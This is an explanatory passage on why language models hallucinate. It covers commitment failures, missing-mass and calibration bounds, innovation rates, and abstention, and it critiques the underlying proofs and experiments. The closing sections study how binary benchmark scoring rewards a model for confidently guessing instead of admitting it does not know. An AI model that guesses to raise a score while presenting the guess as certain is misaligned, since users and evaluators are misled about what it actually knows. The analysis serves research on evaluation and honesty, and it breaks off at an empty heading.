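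A false answer can also begin without a random draw. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, studied models that always output the most probable token. In their theory the latent state is a concept $c$, which is an answer regardless of its wording, and the forecast is a mixture weighted by the model's belief in each concept, $P(c \mid \text{text})$. To measure the support for a concept, they add up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin it, a set they call $S_c$:

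$$P_{\text{mass}}(c) = \sum_{v \in S_c} P(v \mid \text{text})$$

In one example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The tokens "Saint", "St" and "C" have probabilities of 0.244, 0.115 and 0.131, and the concept as a whole has 0.501. But the most probable single token is "Mos", at 0.312, so the model starts to write "Moscow".

Yeom and colleagues call a wrong answer a commitment failure if the model gave the right concept a probability mass of at least 0.2 at the first token. They tested 18 Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters on 3,000 trivia questions. The table shows results for some of the models trained to follow instructions, as percentages of all wrong answers.

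| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Failures with a wrong first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.8B | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 81 (2.9%) |
| Qwen 9B | 2,117 | 667 (32%) | 128 (6.0%) |
| Qwen 72B | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 114 (6.0%) |
| Llama 1B | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 (3.3%) |
| Llama 8B | 2,018 | 657 (33%) | 178 (8.8%) |
| Llama 70B | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 (10.2%) |

Larger models made fewer errors but more commitment failures. Yeom and colleagues conclude that these models give wrong answers despite knowing the right ones, but the evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. In about 80% of the failures, the first token fitted the right answer and a later one was wrong, as when a model writes "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". In such cases, the probability of "Adam" may come almost entirely from "Adam Levine", so it doesn't show that the model knew the answer was "Adam Smith".

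Their first proposition is meant to show that $P_{\text{mass}}$ is close to the model's belief in the concept:

$$\big|P_{\text{mass}}(c) - P(c \mid \text{text})\big| \le (1-\gamma_c) + (K-1)\epsilon$$

Here $\gamma_c$ is the probability that concept $c$ produces a token in $S_c$, $K$ is the number of concepts, and $\epsilon$ is the highest probability that any other concept gives to that set. The bound is useful only if $\epsilon$ is small. The concept Levine always produces "Adam" first, so $\epsilon$ is 1 and the bound is uninformative. If the model assigns probability 0.05 to Smith and 0.45 to Levine, Smith's measured mass would be 0.5.

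This problem doesn't affect failures with a wrong first token, but they make up only 6% of errors in the largest Qwen model and 10% in the largest Llama. In these failures, the wrong token was typically 1.65 times as probable as the right concept in total for Qwen, and 1.45 times for Llama, so the models usually favoured a wrong answer. Choosing the concept with the highest total probability, instead of the most probable token, corrected only 1.8% of these failures for Qwen and 2.4% for Llama.

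Instruction training does not seem to explain how common the failures are, since they made up 42% and 40% of errors in the versions of the two largest models that had no instruction training. It does seem to raise the probability that models give to wrong first tokens, which averaged 0.57 and 0.49 in the instruction-trained models and 0.31 and 0.33 in the others.

The second proposition is close to the argument of Ortega and colleagues. If the model outputs a token from the set of concept $\hat{c}$, and $b$ was its belief in that concept beforehand, the new belief is supposed to be at least

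$$\frac{\gamma_{\hat{c}}\, b}{\gamma_{\hat{c}}\, b + (K-1)\epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon = 0$ this equals 1 whether or not the concept is true, as with "Costa". For other values the bound can fail, because the proof uses $\gamma_{\hat{c}}$, the probability of the whole set, where it needs the probability of the token that appeared. For example, suppose there are two concepts, with $b = 0.4$, $\gamma_{\hat{c}} = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. If the token has probability 0.25 under $\hat{c}$ and 0.1 under the other concept, the new belief is 0.625, below the bound of 0.8. Using the token's own probability would repair the proof.

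The experiments are more informative about how errors start than about how models elaborate them, since the answers were only one to three tokens long. The paper's results for longer answers are inconsistent. When one model hallucinated, the right concept had an average mass of 0.77 at the key step according to the main text, but close to zero at every step according to an appendix.

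## How much probability must go to facts the training data never showed?

A language model can learn a lot about bridges and still not know who designed a particular one, because no training text names the designer. New documents will still mention such facts, so a model trained to predict text has to reserve some probability for them. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) derive a lower bound on the hallucination rate from this observation. The bound depends on the missing mass, the probability that the next document states a fact absent from the corpus. Nobody can measure the missing mass directly, but counting the facts that appear exactly once in the corpus gives an estimate.

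### Facts that appear exactly once

Suppose that ten documents each state one person's birthday. Three give Ada's, two give Ben's, two give Carl's, and Dora's, Emil's and Fay's appear once each. We can estimate the probability that an eleventh document will state a birthday not found in the first ten by removing each document in turn and checking whether the birthday it states appears in the other nine. It is missing for only three of the ten documents, those about Dora, Emil and Fay, which suggests a probability of 0.3.

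That is the Good–Turing estimate, the number of singletons divided by the number of observations. To see why it works, let $p(y)$ be the probability that a document states fact $y$. In $n$ independent documents, the fact appears exactly once with probability $n\,p(y)(1-p(y))^{n-1}$. With $G_n$ for the singleton share and $M_n$ for the missing mass after $n$ documents,

$$\mathbb{E}[G_n] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_y n\,p(y)\,(1-p(y))^{n-1} = \sum_y p(y)\,(1-p(y))^{n-1} = \mathbb{E}[M_{n-1}]$$

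The last step holds because $(1-p(y))^{n-1}$ is the probability that the fact is absent from $n-1$ documents. Mossel and Ohannessian (2019), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, use this identity to show that the estimate's expected value equals the expected missing mass for a corpus with one document fewer, and that the extra document lowers the expected missing mass by at most $1/n$.

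The method comes from wartime codebreaking. McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, recount that the German navy's Enigma operators picked three-letter sequences from a book and tended to reuse entries, such as those at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Alan Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the current entry had been used before. I. J. Good, who worked with him, published the analysis in 1953.

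For a large corpus the estimate is usually close. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its expected squared error is at most about $0.62/n$ for any distribution, so with 10,000 observations the typical error is below 0.008. But even an error that small can be large relative to a tiny missing mass. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no estimator can become accurate in percentage terms for every distribution, however much data it has. In one of their examples, a single outcome has probability $1 - 1/n^2$ under one distribution and $1 - 1/(100n^2)$ under another. Under either distribution, a sample of size $n$ will almost certainly contain only that outcome, although the missing masses differ by a factor of 100.

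The argument also requires independent documents. If someone copied every document in a corpus once, there would be no singletons and the estimate would be zero, but the missing mass would not change. Developers remove many duplicates from training data, but this can make the estimate too high, because deleting one of two independent reports of a fact creates a singleton.

### The world as a latent state

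Kalai and Vempala define a "world" as a probability distribution $p$ over statements. They draw a world from a prior, then draw $n$ documents independently from that world, each with at most one statement. The learner receives only the documents, so it has a posterior over worlds. The world is therefore a latent state, but unlike the topic or author in earlier sections, it is the same for the whole corpus. A model could identify the topic, author and task of every text and still have a posterior spread over more than one world.

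The facts $F$ are the statements with positive probability in the true world. All other statements are the hallucinations $H$. Since every training document is true in this framework, the seen statements $O$ are all facts, and every hallucination belongs to the unseen statements $U$. Das and Srivastava (2026) extend the theory in *Innovation* and point out that this definition involves no independent notion of truth. If the training data are a sample from Wikipedia, the model hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain.

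The theory concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. Kalai and Vempala's example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews were good. They formalise this with three assumptions:

- **Sparse facts:** every possible world has at most $K$ facts, and $K$ is far smaller than the number of statements.
- **Regular facts:** given the corpus, every unseen statement has the same probability $\rho$ of being a fact.
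- **Regular probabilities:** given the corpus, $p(y)$ has the same expected value for every unseen statement.

Regular facts concerns whether a statement is true, and regular probabilities also concerns how often documents would state it. The first two assumptions imply that an unseen statement is unlikely to be true. The expected number of unseen facts is $\rho|U|$, and it can't exceed $K$, so

$$\rho \le \frac{K}{|U|}$$

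As a running example, take 100 million statements, of which 10,000 are facts, and a corpus of 10,000 observations with 2,000 singletons. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 0.2. A world where 100 well-known facts share 74% of the probability equally, and 9,900 obscure facts share the other 26% equally, would typically produce such a corpus. All three assumptions hold if every choice of which statements are facts, and of which facts are well known, is equally likely. In this world, about 7,600 of the 10,000 facts never appear in the corpus.

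Raw frequencies would give the unseen facts zero probability. The 2,000 singletons make up 20% of the observations, but in this world their true probabilities add up to only about 5%. That gap of about 15 percentage points accounts for most of the missing mass, and the rest comes mainly from facts that appeared twice.

### Calibration over statements

Let $g(y)$ be the probability that a trained model outputs statement $y$, in any wording. Kalai and Vempala define calibration over statements because calibrated token probabilities don't guarantee sensible text. Trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are naturally calibrated at the token level but mostly produce gibberish.

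To test calibration, put all statements with the same $g(y)$ into one group, and replace each true probability with the average for its group. Call the resulting distribution $\bar p$. The model is calibrated if $g = \bar p$, and its miscalibration is the total variation distance between them:

$$\mathrm{Mis}(g,p) = \max_S |\bar p(S) - g(S)| = \frac{1}{2}\sum_B |p(B) - g(B)|$$

where $B$ runs over the groups. (A real model gives nearly every statement a different probability, so Kalai and Vempala also allow groups of statements with similar probabilities.) The table applies the definition to three simple models in the running example, with a missing mass of exactly 0.2.

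| Model | $g(U)$ | Miscalibration | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only seen statements, all equally often | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Gives 0.8 to seen and 0.2 to unseen statements, spread evenly within each set | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19998 |
| Gives all 100 million statements the same probability | 0.99998 | 0 | 0.9999 |

The first model avoids hallucination by being miscalibrated, while the last is perfectly calibrated but useless. The second model's hallucination rate never exceeds the singleton share, and the model is nearly calibrated with high probability. Kalai and Vempala use it to show that their lower bound can't be much higher in general.

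### The lower bound

In the form that Das and Srivastava give, the main result is that, with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$g(H) \;\ge\; p(U) - \mathrm{Mis}(g,p) - \frac{2K}{\delta\,|U|}$$

Here $g(H)$ is the hallucination rate and $p(U)$ the missing mass. To prove it, start from the fact that the model's unseen output is either false or true by luck, so $g(H) = g(U) - g(F \cap U)$. By the definition of miscalibration, $g(U)$ is at least $\bar p(U) - \mathrm{Mis}(g,p)$. Therefore

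$$g(H) \;\ge\; p(U) - \mathrm{Mis}(g,p) - \big[p(U) - \bar p(U)\big] - g(F \cap U)$$

The last term is the probability of a lucky guess. Each unseen statement is a fact with probability $\rho$, so the expected value of this term is $\rho\, g(U)$, which is at most $K/|U|$.

The bracket is the probability that averaging moves from unseen statements to seen ones in the same group. For a group $B$ that contains unseen statements, a little algebra shows that this is at most the number of seen statements in the group times the average true probability of its unseen statements:

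$$p(U \cap B) - \bar p(U \cap B) \;\le\; |O \cap B| \cdot \frac{p(U \cap B)}{|U \cap B|}$$

Under regular probabilities, the expected value of the last fraction is at most $1/|U|$ in every group. The groups together contain $|O|$ seen statements, all of them facts, so $|O|$ is at most $K$. The expected total is again at most $K/|U|$.

The two terms together have an expected value of at most $2K/|U|$. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ times its mean with probability at most $\delta$, which gives the error term in the bound.

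In the running example with $\delta = 0.05$, the error term is $2 \times 10{,}000 / (0.05 \times 100{,}000{,}000) = 0.004$. If the missing mass is exactly 0.2, a calibrated model therefore has a hallucination rate of at least $0.2 - 0.004 = 0.196$ with probability 95%. Kalai and Vempala's version of the bound uses the singleton share instead of the missing mass, and subtracts $\sqrt{6\ln(6/\delta)/n}$ for sampling error. The sampling term is 0.054 and the other error term rises to 0.006, so the lower bound falls to about 0.14. This bound is conservative, since the typical sampling error is below 0.008.

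The bound doesn't depend on the network's design or on errors in the training text. Kalai and Vempala suggest that about half of all posts about people's lunches might state facts that appear only once. A calibrated model would then make up about half of its statements about lunches.

### Does training produce the required calibration?

The ideal predictor under log loss is again the posterior predictive distribution, which here averages over worlds: $g(y) = \mathbb{E}[p(y) \mid \text{corpus}]$. It assigns the unseen statements a total probability equal to the expected missing mass, about 0.2 in the example.

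A model can depart from this ideal at a small cost, though. Suppose that it gives a total probability $u$ to unseen statements and keeps the proportions within the seen and unseen sets unchanged. The part of the average loss that depends on $u$ is

$$-0.8 \log(1-u) - 0.2 \log u$$

This loss is lowest at $u = 0.2$, where it equals 0.500 nats, and rises to 0.929 nats at $u = 0.01$. Reducing the model's hallucination rate from 20% to 1% would therefore add 0.43 nats to the loss per document, which is little compared with the total loss on a document of several hundred words.

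Kalai and Vempala make the same point with a model that outputs only the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model. It hallucinates less than 1% of the time, yet its log loss per document is higher by at most $\log_2 100$, about 6.6 bits. A low training loss therefore doesn't prove that a model hallucinates at the predicted rate. Training on log loss still pushes the model towards that rate, because any other value of $u$ increases the loss.

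### Without regular probabilities

If we drop the assumption of regular probabilities, the missing mass might be concentrated on a few unseen statements that happen to be in the same groups as seen ones. We then know only that the expected $p(y)$ of an unseen statement is at most $\rho$, and so at most $K/|U|$. Kalai and Vempala multiply this by $n$, since $n$ documents can contain at most $n$ different statements, and the bound becomes

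$$g(H) \;\ge\; p(U) - \mathrm{Mis}(g,p) - \frac{K(n+1)}{\delta\,|U|}$$

In the running example, the error term is about 20, so the lower bound is roughly −19.8, which is uninformative because a rate cannot be negative.

The growth of this error term with the corpus, which Das and Srivastava note, comes from a loose step in the proof. The number of seen statements can't exceed the number of facts, so $K$ can replace $n$ whenever $n$ is larger, and the error term then stops growing. Its growth is therefore not evidence that enough data could eliminate hallucination. The replacement makes no difference in the example, where $K$ and $n$ are equal, but the error term would be only 0.0002 if there were ten trillion possible statements instead of 100 million. The assumption of regular probabilities matters less when false statements vastly outnumber facts, which Kalai and Vempala expect to be true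 of many kinds of information.

The regularity assumptions do not need to hold exactly either. Kalai and Vempala allow an unseen statement to be up to $r$ times as likely as the average one to be a fact and to appear in the next document. This multiplies the original error term by $r$. In the example, $r = 10$ would reduce the guaranteed rate from 0.196 to 0.16, and $r = 50$ would reduce it to zero.

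### Innovation and hallucination

Das and Srivastava show that a simpler property than calibration is enough. A model "innovates" if it gives positive probability to statements outside its training data, and $g(U)$ is its innovation rate. Hallucination requires innovation, because every seen statement is a fact. Under sparse and regular facts, the converse almost holds:

$$P\big(g(H) > 0 \mid \text{corpus}\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{K}{|U|}$$

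The proof starts with any unseen statement to which the model gives positive probability. This statement is a fact with probability $\rho \le K/|U|$, and otherwise the model hallucinates. In the example, a model that innovates also hallucinates with probability at least 99.99%.

This result is less informative for real language models than it might appear. Most give every possible string at least a tiny probability, so they all innovate, and they all hallucinate with some positive probability. The useful question is how often. Das and Srivastava give two bounds on the rate:

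$$P\left(g(H) \ge g(U)\left(1 - \frac{K}{\delta|U|}\right) \,\Big|\, \text{corpus}\right) \ge 1-\delta, \qquad P\left(g(H) \ge \frac{g(U)}{K+1} \,\Big|\, \text{corpus}\right) \ge 1 - \frac{K}{|U|}$$

The first holds for any $\delta$ between $K/|U|$ and 1. The expected probability on unseen facts is $\rho\,g(U)$, which is at most $g(U)K/|U|$, and Markov's inequality limits how far the actual value can exceed this. With an innovation rate of 0.2 and $\delta = 0.05$, the hallucination rate is at least 0.1996.

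For the second bound, let $m$ be the highest probability the model gives to any unseen statement. If $m$ is at most $g(U)/(K+1)$, the unseen facts, which number at most $K$, have a total probability of at most $Kg(U)/(K+1)$, so falsehoods have at least $g(U)/(K+1)$. If $m$ is larger, the unseen statement with probability $m$ is false with probability at least $1-K/|U|$, and when it is false, it alone puts more than $g(U)/(K+1)$ on falsehoods.

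The model therefore can't lower its expected hallucination rate by spreading or concentrating the probability it gives to unseen statements. Suppose it gives them 0.2 in the running example. If it spreads this evenly, the 7,600 or so unseen facts receive only about 0.000015 in total. If it puts all 0.2 on one statement, that statement has about a 1 in 13,000 chance of being a fact, in which case the model would not hallucinate at all. The expected hallucination rate is just under 0.2 in both cases.

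The second bound guarantees a hallucination rate of at least 0.00002, with 99.99% confidence. Das and Srivastava value it because the other bounds fail at such high confidence, but it adds very little in this example. At 99.98% confidence, the first bound guarantees a rate of at least 0.1, half the innovation rate.

### From innovation back to missing mass

Innovation is a property of the model and its training data, so a developer can measure it by generating text and searching the corpus. To compare their results with the earlier bounds, Das and Srivastava also need a link to the missing mass. Without regular probabilities, the link is

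$$g(U) \;\ge\; \frac{p(U)}{K+1} - \mathrm{Mis}(g,p)$$

The factor $K+1$ allows for the worst case, in which a single unseen fact is in a group with nearly all the other facts, and averaging gives most of its probability to them. Combining this inequality with the first innovation bound gives

$$g(H) \;\ge\; \frac{p(U)}{K+1} - \frac{1}{\delta|U|} - \mathrm{Mis}(g,p)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a calibrated model in the example, this is $0.2/10{,}001 - 0.0000002$, or about 0.00002.

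| Assumptions | Starting from | Confidence | Guaranteed hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse and regular facts, regular probabilities | Missing mass 0.2 | 95% | 0.196 |
| Sparse and regular facts | Missing mass 0.2 | 95% | 0.00002 |
| Sparse and regular facts | Missing mass 0.2 | 99.99% | 0.000000002 |
| Sparse and regular facts | Innovation rate 0.2 | 95% | 0.1996 |

Das and Srivastava describe their missing-mass bound as qualitatively recovering the earlier conclusion under weaker assumptions. That is accurate, since the bound is positive where Kalai and Vempala's is not. But the bound has little practical value here, because a hallucination rate of 1 in 50,000 would be excellent for a chatbot, and a miscalibration of only 0.00002 removes the guarantee.

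The number is small because this kind of calibration requires little of a model. The ideal predictor under log loss gives unseen statements all of the expected missing mass, with or without regular probabilities. If that mass is 0.2, the last row of the table applies to the predictor, and its hallucination rate is at least 0.1996. So the weak bound doesn't mean that well-trained models would rarely hallucinate in worlds without regular probabilities.

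### An experiment with customer reviews

Das and Srivastava tested their theory on n-gram models, which predict each word from the previous $n-1$ words. Their first experiment used a setup that Miao and Kearns had designed to test Kalai and Vempala's theory. The facts were 10,000 invented records, each with a name, date of birth, birthplace, degree, university, job and employer. Every record the models produced that was not in the training data was false, so the innovation and hallucination rates were equal. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that this was predictable, because a new combination of seven unrelated details will almost never match a true record.

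They then trained models with $n$ from 2 to 7 on 2,350 customer reviews of at most 20 words. To identify hallucinations, the researchers labelled about 900 generated texts according to whether each could be a review, and four language models separately judged whether each text was a review. Under the human labels and those of each language model, the hallucination rate closely followed the innovation rate across the six values of $n$.

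This is weak evidence about false claims, because the judges checked whether a text looked like a review, and a fluent review can be false. With $n = 2$, a model mostly strings together pairs of words and often produces nonsense, while with $n = 7$ it mostly copies. Both rates should fall as $n$ increases for this reason alone. Most informal definitions of hallucination would also exclude the nonsense that these judges counted. If a language model wrote fluent, entirely invented reviews, its innovation rate would be high, but all five judges would probably accept the texts as reviews.

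### Where the assumptions fail

The assumption of regular facts excludes any inference from seen facts to unseen ones. Some exceptions barely lower the guaranteed rate. In one of Kalai and Vempala's examples, each person has exactly one lunch per day, so a report of that lunch rules out every other version. With 1,000 people, ten days, 100 foods and 100 restaurants, there are 10,000 true statements among 100 million, as in the running example. If the corpus contains about 2,400 of the lunches, a statement about any other lunch is true with probability 1 in 10,000, while the average over all unseen statements is about 1 in 13,000. The factor $r$ is therefore only 1.3 for this corpus, and the guaranteed rate falls from 0.196 to about 0.195.

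Positive inferences are more damaging to the argument. If Alexa and Ben always have lunch together, a report of her lunch reveals his. Suppose the missing mass is 0.2 and such inferences cover 0.12 of it. A calibrated model could give these facts a probability of 0.12 without stating anything false, and only the remaining 0.08 would lead to hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala deal with this by leaving predictable facts out of the set of statements, but they acknowledge that the boundary is unclear. For example, the report about Alexa's sandwich implies that she has eaten at Salumeria at some point, which is a different but overlapping fact.

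Facts also have to be sparse for the bound to be informative. The birthdays of 10,000 people, with 365 possible dates for each, give only 3.65 million possible statements, which raises the error term $2K/(\delta|U|)$ to 0.11. With the same missing mass of 0.2, the guaranteed rate would be 0.09 even if the regularity assumptions held exactly. The expected rate would still be close to 0.2, since only about one guess in 365 would be right by luck. For a question with two possible answers, half of all guesses would be right and the bound would be uninformative.

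Deciding which statements are unseen is also difficult. If the corpus contains "Ada was born on 3 March", the sentence "Ada's birthday is 3 March" is a new string that states the same fact. Kalai and Vempala avoid the problem by assuming a function that maps every document to the statement it makes. An innovation rate based on exact strings would count true paraphrases as innovations. The theorem wouldn't apply to them, because a paraphrase of a seen fact is far more likely to be true than a random unseen string.

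Das and Srivastava therefore also tried a "semantic innovation rate", which uses a model to represent sentences as vectors and counts a text as new only if its cosine similarity to every training text is below 0.95. This rate also followed the judges' hallucination rates. But it could make the opposite mistake with arbitrary facts. The false sentence "Ada was born on 4 March" differs from the true one by one digit, so their similarity could easily exceed 0.95, and the false date would not count as new.

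The theory also assumes that the model generates text without a prompt. Kalai and Vempala point out that prompts can make hallucination less or more likely. If a prompt contains all the facts, the model needn't supply any, whereas a prompt such as "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named" has no true completion. Kalai and colleagues later extended the argument to cover prompts and abstentions.

The bound applies separately to each type of fact, and some types have few singletons. Kalai and Vempala's main example is references to books and articles. Authors and institutions publicise their papers, so even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on several web pages. The missing mass for references is therefore probably low, and the theory gives no statistical reason for a model to invent them. Yet invented references were among the best-known hallucinations when the paper appeared, and Kalai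 and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be responsible. They also exclude systematic facts, such as the result of comparing two numbers, because a model can learn the rule and apply it to cases that were not in the corpus.

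## Why does a model guess when it does not know?

DeepSeek-V3 could have said "I don't know" instead of giving three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday. To explain why it guessed, Kalai and colleagues extend the missing-mass theory to prompts and abstentions. They argue that pretraining produces a model that guesses, and that developers compare models using tests that reward it for continuing to guess. The preprint came out in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version with new experiments in April 2026.

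### Writing statements and checking them

The theory divides plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors, and assumes that all training text is valid. The error rate, err, is the probability that the model outputs a text in $E$. Kalai and colleagues relate it to a yes/no task that they call Is-It-Valid. Half of the statements in this task come from the training distribution $p$, and half are errors drawn uniformly from $E$. A language model $q$ can serve as the classifier: call a statement valid if $q$ gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and otherwise call it an error. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of statements that this classifier gets wrong, then

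$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |q(T) - p(T)|$$

where $T$ is the set of statements above the threshold. The term $\delta$ compares how often the model outputs such statements with how often they occur in real text.

Suppose texts state the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, and a model has learned 800 of the birthdays and has no information about the other 200. Of the 365,000 possible statements, 1,000 are valid and 364,000 are errors. The model gives each known birthday a probability of 0.001. For each of the other people, it spreads 0.001 evenly over the 365 dates, so each date gets 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000. The classifier therefore rejects all of these dates, including the 200 true ones, which make up a tenth of the test. Since $\delta$ is zero, the error rate must be at least $0.2 - 0.003 = 0.197$,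 and the actual rate is 0.199.

The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. Each false statement above it makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, and the model outputs it with probability greater than $1/|E|$. Each such statement therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid statements it rejects. Because all real text is valid, the probability that real text falls below the threshold is twice these mistakes' share of the test. The model's output falls below the threshold with at least that probability minus $\delta$. Valid statements contribute at most $|V|/|E|$ to the output's probability of falling there, since there are at most $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, and errors make up the rest.

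The table applies the inequality to other models in the same example.

| Model | $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ | $\delta$ | Guaranteed error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads 0.2 evenly over the unknown birthdays | 0.100 | 0 | 0.197 | 0.199 |
| Spreads only 0.05 over them | 0.100 | 0.15 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| Picks one wrong date for each unknown person | 0.100 | 0.2 | None | 0.200 |
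| States only the 800 known birthdays | 0.100 | 0.2 | None | 0 |
| Gives all 365,000 statements the same probability | 0.500 | 0 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that generating valid text is harder than classifying it. This is slightly misleading, because $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the error rate of a classifier built from the model itself. The inequality meaningfully constrains the model when no classifier could do well, as with birthdays that no training text mentions. Like the missing-mass bound, it also requires wrong answers to far outnumber right ones.

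### Why log loss favours many small guesses

The bound matters for real models only if training makes $\delta$ small. To see why it should, multiply the probabilities of all statements in $T$ by a factor $s$ and rescale so that the total is still one. The part of the log loss that depends on $s$ is

$$-p(T)\log s + \log\big(1 - q(T) + s\,q(T)\big)$$

The derivative of the loss at $s = 1$ is $q(T) - p(T)$, whose size is $\delta$. If $\delta$ isn't zero, a small change in $s$ will reduce the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. A network flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore end up with a small $\delta$.

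This is a weak form of calibration, because it constrains only the total probability above the threshold. The full log loss also determines how a model should divide the rest. If a person's birthday could be any date, spreading the probability evenly gives an average loss of $\ln 365$, or 5.90 nats. Putting half the probability on one date raises this to 6.57. An ideal base model (one that has had only pretraining) therefore gives every date a small probability. When it has to answer, it samples a single date, which looks as definite as a birthday it has learned.

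### Why abstentions in the training text don't solve the problem

Kalai and colleagues extend the inequality to questions. The threshold becomes one divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The ratio $|V|/|E|$ becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by that same smallest number. A birthday question has two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the ratio is 2/364, or about 0.005.

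They then consider arbitrary facts. Each question $c$ has one correct answer, chosen at random from its possible answers, and the correct answers to different questions are independent. A training example on that question gives the answer with probability $\alpha_c$ and otherwise says "I don't know". A question is a singleton if exactly one training example answers it. Dividing the number of singletons by the number of examples, $N$, gives the singleton rate, sr. With probability at least 99%, any algorithm that learns from these examples produces a model with

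$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to question $c$. Kalai and colleagues start the proof from the Good–Turing estimate of missing mass. They also show that some calibrated model does almost as well as the bound allows, with an error rate of at most $\text{sr} - \text{sr}/(\max_c|E_c|+1) + 13/\sqrt{N}$. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 0.2 and a calibrated model, the two limits are as follows.

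| Training examples | Error rate of any calibrated model is at least | Some calibrated model achieves at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | No guarantee | 0.329 |
| 1 million | 0.077 | 0.212 |
| 100 million | 0.180 | 0.201 |

The sampling term is large, so the theorem gives a useful guarantee only for a large corpus.

In this setting, a model can't use the abstentions in its training text to learn when to abstain, because the writers' abstentions are unrelated to which answers the corpus contains. If $\alpha_c$ is 0.75 for every question, the ideal predictor outputs "I don't know" a quarter of the time, even for questions whose answers were in the corpus. The rest of the time it gives an answer, even if it has to guess. A model that always abstained would make no errors, but its $\delta$ would be 0.75. Real text is probably even less useful for learning when to abstain, since people who don't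 know someone's birthday rarely write about it.

### When a model can't represent the pattern

Some errors have a different cause. A model may be unable to represent a pattern however often the pattern appears in training. Take all the Is-It-Valid classifiers that a given type of model could produce, with any parameters and any threshold, and let opt be the lowest error rate among them. Then $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ in the inequality is at least opt. For multiple-choice questions with $C$ options and one right answer, Kalai and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't require calibration:

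$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\text{opt}$$

One example is a trigram model that completes "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, here "out of", so it gives "her mind" the same probability in both cases. Any classifier made from the model must therefore be wrong about each completion for one of the two openings, which makes its error rate 1/2. With two possible completions ($C = 2$), the generation error rate is also at least 1/2. A longer context would help, but more training text would not.

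Counting letters may be a modern case of errors caused by a poorly fitting model. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. The model receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and found one D. Kalai and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-V3 was a poor fit for the task, assuming that the two models had similar training data. They also mention causes of error that their theorems leave out, such as falsehoods in the training text and prompts that differ greatly from it.

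### How scoring rewards a guess

Further training after pretraining reduces hallucination, but most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best answer is right with probability $r$, answering earns $r$ points on average and saying "I don't know" earns none, so guessing raises the average score whenever $r$ is above 0. On 3,650 questions about strangers' birthdays, a model that guessed every time would score 10 points on average and make about 3,640 errors, while a model that abstained would score 0.

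A penalty for errors changes this. If an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points and abstaining costs nothing, the expected score for answering is

$$r - (1-r)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{r-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $r$ is greater than $t$. For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points, and a birthday guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right loses 2.99 points on average. (The preprint mistakenly gives the penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds. The *Nature* version corrects it.)

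| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for an error | Expected score at $r = 1/365$ | At $r = 0.6$ | At $r = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.99 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.99 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.97 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Examiners have long used such penalties, for example in India's engineering entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues newly propose stating the rule in the prompt, which they call an open rubric, and doing so in the main benchmarks instead of adding specialised tests of hallucination. A model with accurate confidence estimates could then choose optimally between answering and abstaining at every threshold. If the threshold is unstated, a model that scores well under one penalty may score badly under another.

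A small survey from June 2025 examined how common binary scoring is among ten tests that appear on or make up four popular leaderboards. The tests included GPQA and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions). Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which uses language models to grade replies to real users on a 10-point scale. Its rubric assigns 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations, so it may also favour guessing. One of the leaderboards, HELM, belongs to a larger collection in which some tests treat abstention as correct.

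### What happens when a model abstains

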